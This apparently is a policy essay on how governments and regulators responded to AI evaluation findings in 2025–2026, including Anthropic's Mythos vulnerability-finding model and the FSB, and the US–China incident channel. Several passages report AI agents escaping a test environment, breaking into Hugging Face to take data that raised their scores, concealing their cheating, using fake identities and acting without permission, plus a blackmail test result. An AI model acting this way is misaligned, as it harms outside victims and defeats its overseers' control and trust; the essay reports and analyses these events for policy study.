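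California came closer to basing policy on such findings. In June 2025, an expert group appointed by the governor reported that evidence of risks from AI-assisted weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft. In September, the state passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. The law counts a model's deception of its own developer as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it, so Anthropic would not have had to report the blackmail result. A sensible reason for the exclusion is that a company might run fewer tests if it had to report every bad result to a regulator.

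Internationally, the main effect was that the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley included the findings. The report is a channel for sharing information, but ChatGPT had already prompted its creation.

Both kinds of finding were easy to set aside, since neither gave officials a problem they had to fix right away. Critics could call the blackmail scenario contrived. In the biological case, Anthropic said only that it could not rule out the danger, and it announced safeguards the same day.

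### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that needed fixing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before anyone can repair them. The model could also combine several flaws into a single attack without human direction, and could work from a finished program without seeing its source code.

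The same ability helps whoever has it first, whether they want to repair software or break into it. Anthropic therefore gave access to companies that could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in widely used software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Press reports put the number at about 40, while Anthropic described a group of launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, plus more than 40 other organisations. By May the White House had asked the company not to widen access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*.

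This finding was purely about capability, and nobody had yet come to harm. It was also a developer's claim about its own unreleased product. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* quotes a European bank executive who thought it was serious "if what they say is true", but too early to judge. The claim was easier to check than most, though, because a software maker that receives a report of a flaw can see whether the flaw is there. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed within days that Mythos had shown "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", and a security officer whom Kutler and Weldon interviewed said that Microsoft, Oracle and others were issuing many more patches as a result.

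Anthropic warned that others would soon have the same capabilities. The week after the announcement, OpenAI began sharing a specialised cybersecurity model with vetted users. By early July Anthropic itself was selling Fable 5, a constrained version of its newer Mythos 5, after a US export control order had interrupted access in June. By then a Chinese developer, Z.ai, also had a model that reportedly rivalled Fable 5. So defenders had a head start of perhaps three months.

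### From the Treasury to the Financial Stability Board

The US government reacted first. In the week of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest Wall Street banks to discuss Mythos. Bloomberg's report of the meeting alarmed officials abroad, who assumed the Americans knew something they did not.

Many of those officials were about to travel to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. According to The Irish Times, Mythos was all that many people wanted to talk about, but The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* reports that the war in the Middle East still dominated the talks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Christine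 Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that everybody wanted a governance framework but none existed. On 15 April the finance chiefs of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, discussed creating an international framework for overseeing AI, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Bloomberg. One of them said that there was support for exploring the idea, but that the way forward was unclear.

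The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also met that Wednesday. The G20 governments created the board after the 2008 crisis to watch for financial risks that could cross borders. Bailey chairs it, and its members include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. They agreed to pool what they knew about Mythos. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Tiff Macklem, the Canadian central banker who leads the board's work on monitoring risks, as saying the aim was for everybody to be "working with the right information". Macklem added that there was no immediate attack or crisis.

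Some members had much more information to share than others. Large American banks were already testing Mythos, while most European regulators and banks had not seen it. British banks still had not secured access at the end of May. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury said in a joint statement that frontier models let attackers work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. According to Esposito (2026), the statement mostly reinforced the resilience rules that British financial firms already had to follow. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the regulators of doing too little about AI, and its chair, Meg Hillier, doubted that the financial system was ready for a major AI-related incident.

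In May the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB's finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos had found. Bailey had requested the briefing. A spokesperson told Reuters (2026) that the FSB welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms.

### What came of the briefing

The FSB's public announcements in June and August do not mention the briefing, so the only way to judge its effect is by what the FSB did next. After its members met in London on 1 June, the FSB (2026) named powerful frontier models and the war as the two new developments that had complicated the risks to the financial system. It also warned that rushed software repairs could create new problems, but it announced no action specific to Mythos.

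Later that month the FSB published a consultation draft of twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, and it issued the final version on 15 October. These practices are the most tangible product of the period, but Mythos probably didn't prompt them. The United States had requested them as that year's chair of the G20, and a draft was ready for the June meeting, so the work had probably started before April. The FSB stated in the consultation that it had not developed the practices to address the new risks from frontier models, though some would help. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version said more about AI agents. The final version included the case of a life insurer whose testers manipulated its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

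The practices also fall short of a common standard. They cover topics such as board oversight, human supervision and dependence on outside AI suppliers, and each firm may adapt them to its size and risks. The Basel III rules on bank capital have no direct legal force either, but the governments behind them promised to write them into national law. The sound practices include no such commitment. National supervisors might still come to judge firms against them, and voluntary guidance sometimes becomes a requirement in practice this way.

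In a letter to the G20 published by the FSB on 31 August, Bailey went further and asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models worldwide. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his previous two letters had focused on other subjects, so AI had clearly risen on the agenda. It is harder to say how much of this was due to Mythos, because models in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had by then acted against outside computer systems without permission (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

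The letter was also a request to others. The FSB's members supervise banks, insurers and markets, and most have no say over when an AI company releases a model. The FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". It could press banks to patch faster and recover better after an attack. Governments reacted to bird flu in the 2000s in much the same way, by preparing for the harm rather than addressing its source.

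Members of the Financial Stability Board met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026) that they agreed advanced models had raised the risks to the financial system, and that they made AI one of their priorities for 2027. They discussed further work on keeping financial services running during disruptions, on AI and fraud, and on whether to update their existing documents. The final work plan is due in early 2027, at least nine months after Anthropic's announcement and long after the defenders' head start ended.

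| Date in 2026 | Response | Step of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 April | Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs | None (domestic) |
| 15 April | G7 finance chiefs discuss a framework for AI | Below a statement, since they agreed no text |
| From mid-April | FSB members share information on Mythos | Information channel, without any duty to share |
| By June | British authorities issue a joint statement | None (domestic) |
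| 1 June | FSB names frontier models as a new risk | Statement |
| 31 August | Bailey asks the G20 to support safe release | Statement by the chair |
| 15 October | FSB completes its sound practices | Voluntary guidance to firms, short of a common standard |
| 16–17 November | FSB makes AI a priority for 2027 | Statement |

Mythos therefore got governments as far as the second step, but the channel for sharing information was weak. A private company chose what to disclose, under a White House request to limit access, and officials shared the information voluntarily. After Chernobyl, states took on a duty to warn one another of nuclear accidents, but after Mythos no government had to promise to pass on the next such finding.

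### Why financial regulators moved first

The spring meetings explain much of the speed. Finance ministers and central bankers from most of the world were due in Washington about a week after the announcement, so nobody had to convene them. But officials don't always use a meeting that is already scheduled. The G7 leaders met in Canada less than four weeks after Anthropic published the blackmail and weapons findings in 2025, and their statement on AI was about prosperity and adoption. Scheduled meetings also don't explain the bank chiefs' meeting, which Bessent and Powell called specially, or Bailey's request for a briefing in May.

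Having a forum also mattered. Without the FSB, Bailey could have asked Anthropic to brief the Bank of England, but he would have had less standing to ask on behalf of the G20's finance ministries. Other existing forums did less, however. The network of AI institutes had been running since 2024 and knew far more about the technology than the FSB did. When two developers took precautions over biological weapons in 2025, neither the World Health Organization nor the Biological Weapons Convention seems to have treated the news as urgent.

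The FSB was not an obvious body to handle the problem. The Star reports that it had mostly played a minor role on cyber risk, because some members were reluctant to be open in a group that includes China and left the subject to the G7. Their reluctance is understandable, because a list of unrepaired flaws in a country's banking software would be very useful to a hostile government, whereas a warning about a radioactive cloud does not help anyone attack the country that issues it. A channel for sharing such findings may have to be narrower than the nuclear one, or leave technical details out of its warnings until the flaws are fixed.

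The threat to regulators' own institutions explains more of the response to Mythos than the timing or the forum does. It is the clearest difference from the 2025 findings, which concerned dangers to people in general rather than to anything a particular official was responsible for. Banks use the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos had found flaws, and if a bank failed, its supervisors would have to answer for it. IMF analysts already had an explanation of how the damage would spread. In their account, extreme losses from a cyberattack make it harder for banks to borrow, raise doubts about their solvency and then disrupt markets.

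Hospitals and power companies use much of the same software, but no international body of health or energy regulators seems to have moved as fast. Finance may differ because its supervisors already see a weak bank abroad as their own problem. Bailey argued in May that banks are so heavily interconnected that the spillovers were too big for a purely national approach. Supervisors had learned that in 2008, which fits Kingdon's view that an event holds attention when it reinforces an existing worry.

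We can't tell from one case how officials would have responded to a finding like Mythos in August, with no meeting due, or in a sector without a body like the FSB. My guess is that central bankers would still have reacted, but a few weeks later and with less talk of a global framework. It would be harder to get a similar response to a finding that models deceive their overseers, because no established group of regulators would see its own institutions at risk.

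## What followed when AI models escaped a test in July 2026?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into another company's computers. This behaviour finding had a real victim, unlike Anthropic's blackmail test of 2025, in which the victim was fictional. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers considered the incident the first real-world case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's control. Many people called it a warning shot. It did far less damage than the Torrey Canyon or Chernobyl, but it was more than a bad test score, so governments had more reason to respond to it than to any earlier evaluation.

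### An evaluation with a victim

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported an unusually automated attack on its systems. AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had taken thousands of actions on those systems over a weekend. The company went to the police without knowing who was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing to see how well they could exploit vulnerable software. Staff had turned off some safeguards for the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The models got out of what OpenAI had called a "highly isolated" environment and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. They broke in and took information that helped them score higher.

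Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to conceal their cheating. The number involved makes it hard to treat the break-in as one freak run, but the agents were exchanging messages, so they were not 700 independent cases.

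On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute's investigation found that an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. One agent used fake identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The institute did not think any harm had resulted.

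Strictly speaking, the agents in the British tests did not escape, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. It had also switched off filters that block malicious behaviour and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods, and the institute could not tell whether the agents understood that their targets were real. All of this makes the finding weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. But the institute has no product to sell, so critics who suspected OpenAI of advertising its models' power could not say the same of the British government.

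Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that Claude had breached three companies during tests. Two developers and a government institute had therefore reported similar behaviour within about two weeks, which might achieve more than a single finding. The Hugging Face break-in also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, although it mainly lacked serious damage. It was sudden, it had an identifiable victim, and most officials probably learned of OpenAI's role when the public did.

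### Four and a half months of responses

| Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure | Event | Step of coordination | Who stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 7 | "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees | None (appeal to the US government) | – |
| 5 August | 15 | Press reports of the British institute's incidents | None | – |
| 20 September | 61 | The United States proposes an incident alert system to China | Information channel, proposed | – |
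| 22 September | 63 | Call by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Statement | United States, China, UK, France, Japan, India |
| 23 September | 64 | UN Security Council meeting on AI | Discussion | United States objects to new global structures |
| 26 September | 67 | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Information channel, promised | All other countries |
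| 30 September | 71 | US Senate hearing | None (domestic) | OpenAI's chief executive |
| 9 November | 111 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Statement | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| 19 November | 121 | Trump and Xi favour "minimum guardrails" | Spoken statement | All other countries |
| 23 November | 125 | António Guterres calls for a global framework | None (appeal) | – |

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it was mainly about AI that takes over AI research, and the timing alone does not show that the break-in prompted it.

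The call of 22 September was the most ambitious text. The leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore were among the signatories (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories asked companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. These requests amount to the third step of coordination and part of the fourth, but the call itself reaches only the first. None of the signatory countries is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or a leading Chinese developer.

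France convened the Security Council the next day, and the heads of three AI companies spoke. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both asked governments to set safeguards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that preventing disaster could not be left to them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". President Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

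Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call in November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

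### What can be put down to the incident?

A Senate homeland security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", with the break-in as its central example. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to consider strict liability (liability without proof of fault) where AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit meritless but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

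Senators at the hearing did not agree on limits, largely because they disagreed about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents loose in its economy. So the domestic response already depended partly on what senators expected China to do.

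Of the international texts, the call by the 21 countries has the clearest link to the incident. According to Stanciuc, it refers to AI systems that have recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. This closely matches the events of July and August. The same leaders might have issued a statement on AI anyway, since governments have done so at most international gatherings on the subject since Bletchley.

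The Security Council meeting needed less prompting, because the Council had already debated AI in July 2023 and September 2025, and the UN General Assembly brings ministers to New York every September. But the incident probably influenced who spoke. The speakers included Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he cited the July attack as a reason for greater transparency and stronger global standards on disclosing incidents. Altman, Amodei and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also asked for ways to report incidents.

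Guterres had already backed the idea of an international AI agency in 2023. In his November call, he repeated that position and added a deadline. France has promoted AI declarations since it hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, and the Paris Call continued that effort.

The timing of the responses also suggests that the diplomatic calendar mattered more than the alarm. Apart from Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20 at the end of August, governments took no notable joint step for two months after the disclosure. Then four of the events in the table took place in one week, while leaders were in New York for the General Assembly and Xi was about to visit Washington. Scheduled meetings had also sped up the response to Mythos. West Germany asked for a special session after Chernobyl, but no government seems to have done so in July.

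The incident may have had more influence on what governments asked for. The 21 countries, the speakers at the Security Council, the United States, China and the signatories of the Paris Call all took up some form of incident reporting. The idea was not new, but a company had just been attacked without knowing who was responsible, and prompt notice would have helped it. Governments had adopted the nuclear notification convention in response to a similar complaint after Chernobyl.

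### Were the United States and China already heading for a channel?

The agreement between the United States and China would be the most valuable result of the incident if the incident had caused it, since no limit on frontier AI can work without both countries. But the agreement has a long history. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of a "red phone for AI" to high-level talks between the two countries in Woodside, California, in 2023. Xi seemed to favour such a channel. The first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the two sides had expected different conversations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts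 who wanted export controls lifted.

Unofficial talks went further. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for a thirteenth round. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that they worked through specific scenarios to improve their shared understanding of "loss of control". Some specialists in both countries had therefore practised talking about such a case before a model escaped in July 2026.

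Trump and Xi agreed to restart the official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirming the agreement to launch "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* dates the confirmation to 19 May. The leaders had met about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the headline of *Fears of an AI breakthrough* credits such fears with bringing the two countries into talks. If the headline is right, the alarming evaluation result that helped start the dialogue was the capability finding of April.

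The dialogue did not change the American government's view of what mattered most. A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the relationship with China, said the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

On 20 September Bessent proposed in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Americans had reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats. Chip export controls, which China most wanted to reopen, were not on the agenda. Both governments announced the result within a week. *U.S. and China agree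 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House published its version late on 25 September, Washington time. That version used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

The agreement in May is much better evidence that the dialogue came before the incident than the wording of the announcements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's first report, put "the next round" of the dialogue in November, which might suggest that officials had been negotiating quietly since before the incident. A simpler explanation is that both governments were counting the New York meeting as the first round. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the delegations talked about AI there, and the White House also wrote of a "next exchange".

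The July incident could explain why Washington put a channel for incidents at the centre of its proposal, since public accounts of the May meeting mention only a dialogue. The reported plan to discuss the misuse of agents also supports this explanation, but the official passages announcing the channel do not give the break-in as a reason. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports that the two countries agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An AI hotline fits that wider effort, so it might have appeared without any escaped model. The incident probably made the channel more likely and more prominent, but on this evidence it did not create the willingness to talk.

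### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

In their official texts, the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

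Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi both saw value in at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. But Trump also spoke against strong regulation that day, as covered in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

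Bessent afterwards singled out an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This could matter a good deal, but it concerns weapons rather than models that escape from tests. It also extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

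By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a separate round of the dialogue. They may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. If so, the exchange was between two presidents who had many other subjects to cover, and no technical results have become public.

There is no public sign that the channel is operating either. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the two countries were still developing it, and that Bessent had given no start date or details of how they would handle alerts. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, by contrast, lists the facts a state must report.

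A working channel could help keep an AI escape from being mistaken for a state attack. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If escaped American models had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials might well have suspected American intelligence, and an early call from Washington could have prevented retaliation. Bessent similarly said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Neither country has to slow its developers to get this benefit, which helps explain how a US government that rejects global AI rules could propose the channel.

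A government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in. Until developers have to report such events to their own governments, an alert between Washington and Beijing will depend on companies disclosing them voluntarily. Booth reports that the California and New York laws on AI incidents apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature's original version would have covered this case, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. In August, Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* that the incident exposed deep flaws in both AI regulation and the laboratories' own security.

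### Miami and the British presidency

The United States will host the G20 leaders in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects Trump and Xi to discuss unresolved tariff issues there. The United States objected to new global structures in September, so it is unlikely to steer the group towards limits on AI, despite Bailey's letter.

Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards to ensure that AI development is safe. If Britain succeeded, governments would reach the third step of coordination. Britain did not sign the 21 countries' call, even though that call asked for much the same thing. It may not have wanted to back a text that Washington disliked just before trying to bring Washington into an agreement.

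The G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so either could block a British text. Voluntary technical guidance has a better chance of being adopted. The current US administration has objected to new institutions and to rules that would constrain development, but it does not reject every joint text on the subject, since the United States requested the FSB's sound practices.

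### A warning shot that worked, or mostly words?

Some analysts regard the response as a real advance. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports their view that the new AI channel may have been the most consequential outcome of the Washington summit, ahead of the tariff truce. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable. In 2024 China had treated runaway AI as an academic worry, but two years later it agreed to a channel for AI incidents even though the United States had kept chip controls out of the talks. Leaders of 21 countries also publicly called for verification and for agreed thresholds, which few heads of government had done before. On this reading, the incident worked as a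 warning shot because governments began building a way to handle the next incident before anyone had been seriously hurt.

Sceptics can accept these facts and still call the response mostly words. The channel has no published rules, and the countries that asked for the most have the least control over frontier developers. The American position hardly moved. Bessent put the race with China first in June, before the incident, and in November he still described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. No government that had opposed limits on AI is known to have dropped its opposition because of the break-in. Such a reversal would have been much stronger evidence than a new statement that the incident triggered coordination.

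The sceptical reading is more convincing on standards and limits, where governments have so far only made requests. The optimists have a better case on information channels, although the incident was only one cause of progress there, alongside Mythos, the agreement in May and years of unofficial talks. It is early to judge, since the British presidency has not begun. But the 1986 nuclear conventions were ready for signature 153 days after the Chernobyl explosion. To match that pace, the United States and China would have to agree by 21 December on which incidents the AI channel covers and what each must tell the other.

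## Would a test result convince those who doubt the danger?

People who already worry about AI will cite almost any alarming result, so a result can change policy only if it convinces people who doubt the danger. Doubters may discount it for several reasons, some of them sound. They may think the test was contrived or that the developer benefits from the alarm. The evidence may also be secret, experts may disagree about what it implies, and earlier warnings may not have come true.

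### What sceptics said would change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a study that addressed this question directly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at the study's funder and members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists.

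For eight weeks the groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Some of the worried group's movement had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

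The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Few evaluation results would be more alarming. Yet for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

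The 5% is an average over both possible answers, so it does not show how far a positive finding alone would move a sceptic. Part of the narrowing would come from worried participants relaxing if years passed without such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an informative question, in which a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some finding:

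- If the finding comes, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%.
- If it does not, the estimate falls to 0.41%.
- The average is still 1%, since 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.

This sceptic's estimate would more than triple and still be far below the 25% at which the typical worried participant started.

The study was small, and its participants were predicting their own reactions, which people often get wrong. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but expected real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to sway them. The break-in of July 2026 was such a demonstration, but it resolves only part of the question about METR. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and hid their cheating, but this doesn't show they could survive an attempt to switch them off.

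Superforecasters have also badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's larger 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred, and the AI specialists had underestimated progress too. This may not have changed many minds about catastrophe, because progress in many capabilities was not a strong crux in the 2023 study. A person can accept that AI is improving much faster than expected and still think it very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

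But governments may not need to convince the sceptics. One sceptic in the study called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance. The asteroid network also issues warnings at a 1% risk.

For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information. If officials behave similarly, a finding about an American model would carry more weight in Beijing once Chinese scientists had reproduced it.

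### A contrived test, or an advertisement?

After the July break-in, critics again objected that the test was contrived, as they had with Anthropic's blackmail test, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Three months later, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that the agents had not been properly restricted and had simply followed a logical route to an outside server.

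Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but it explains much less well why they spent days trying to conceal what they had done. Evaluators also remove safeguards on purpose to learn what a model could do if someone else removed them, though they learn less about ordinary use from such tests.

Critics also ask who gains from the alarm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public should treat extreme risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial arguing that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The article replies that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading scientists so confidently, and that the bar for taking such dangers seriously should be low. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos started the same argument. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thought the announcement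 was probably somewhere between superb marketing and proper caution. A company's motive alone does little to settle whether its claim is true when others can check it, as software makers could with Mythos.

Klonick, a law professor, is more concerned with what hype does to the law. She objects that OpenAI described its own failure of control as the feat of extraordinarily capable models, so its apology also advertised them shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. OpenAI even gave Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, access to its models for defence, which made it a customer. Klonick does not claim that OpenAI staged the break-in.

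Klonick thinks this account of the break-in steers legislators to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to build ways to shut down or slow their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A kill switch is meant for a machine too powerful to control, but Klonick blames the company, which she says disabled its safeguards, set up its test environment badly and exposed an outsider to harm. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal tests and liability for damage to third parties. She adds that a poor rule is hard to replace once companies have adapted to it, and gives website cookie notices as an example.

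The breach was real, though, and the victim was independent of OpenAI. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that Hugging Face disclosed it first. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later produced their own postmortem, which is discussed in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026). The claim that the models were highly capable does not depend on OpenAI's word either. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Klonick's point is that OpenAI made the best of a crisis it had not wanted. A speaker on a Tech Policy Press podcast dismissed the talk of hype because no laboratory would want such an incident, but that does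 not answer Klonick.

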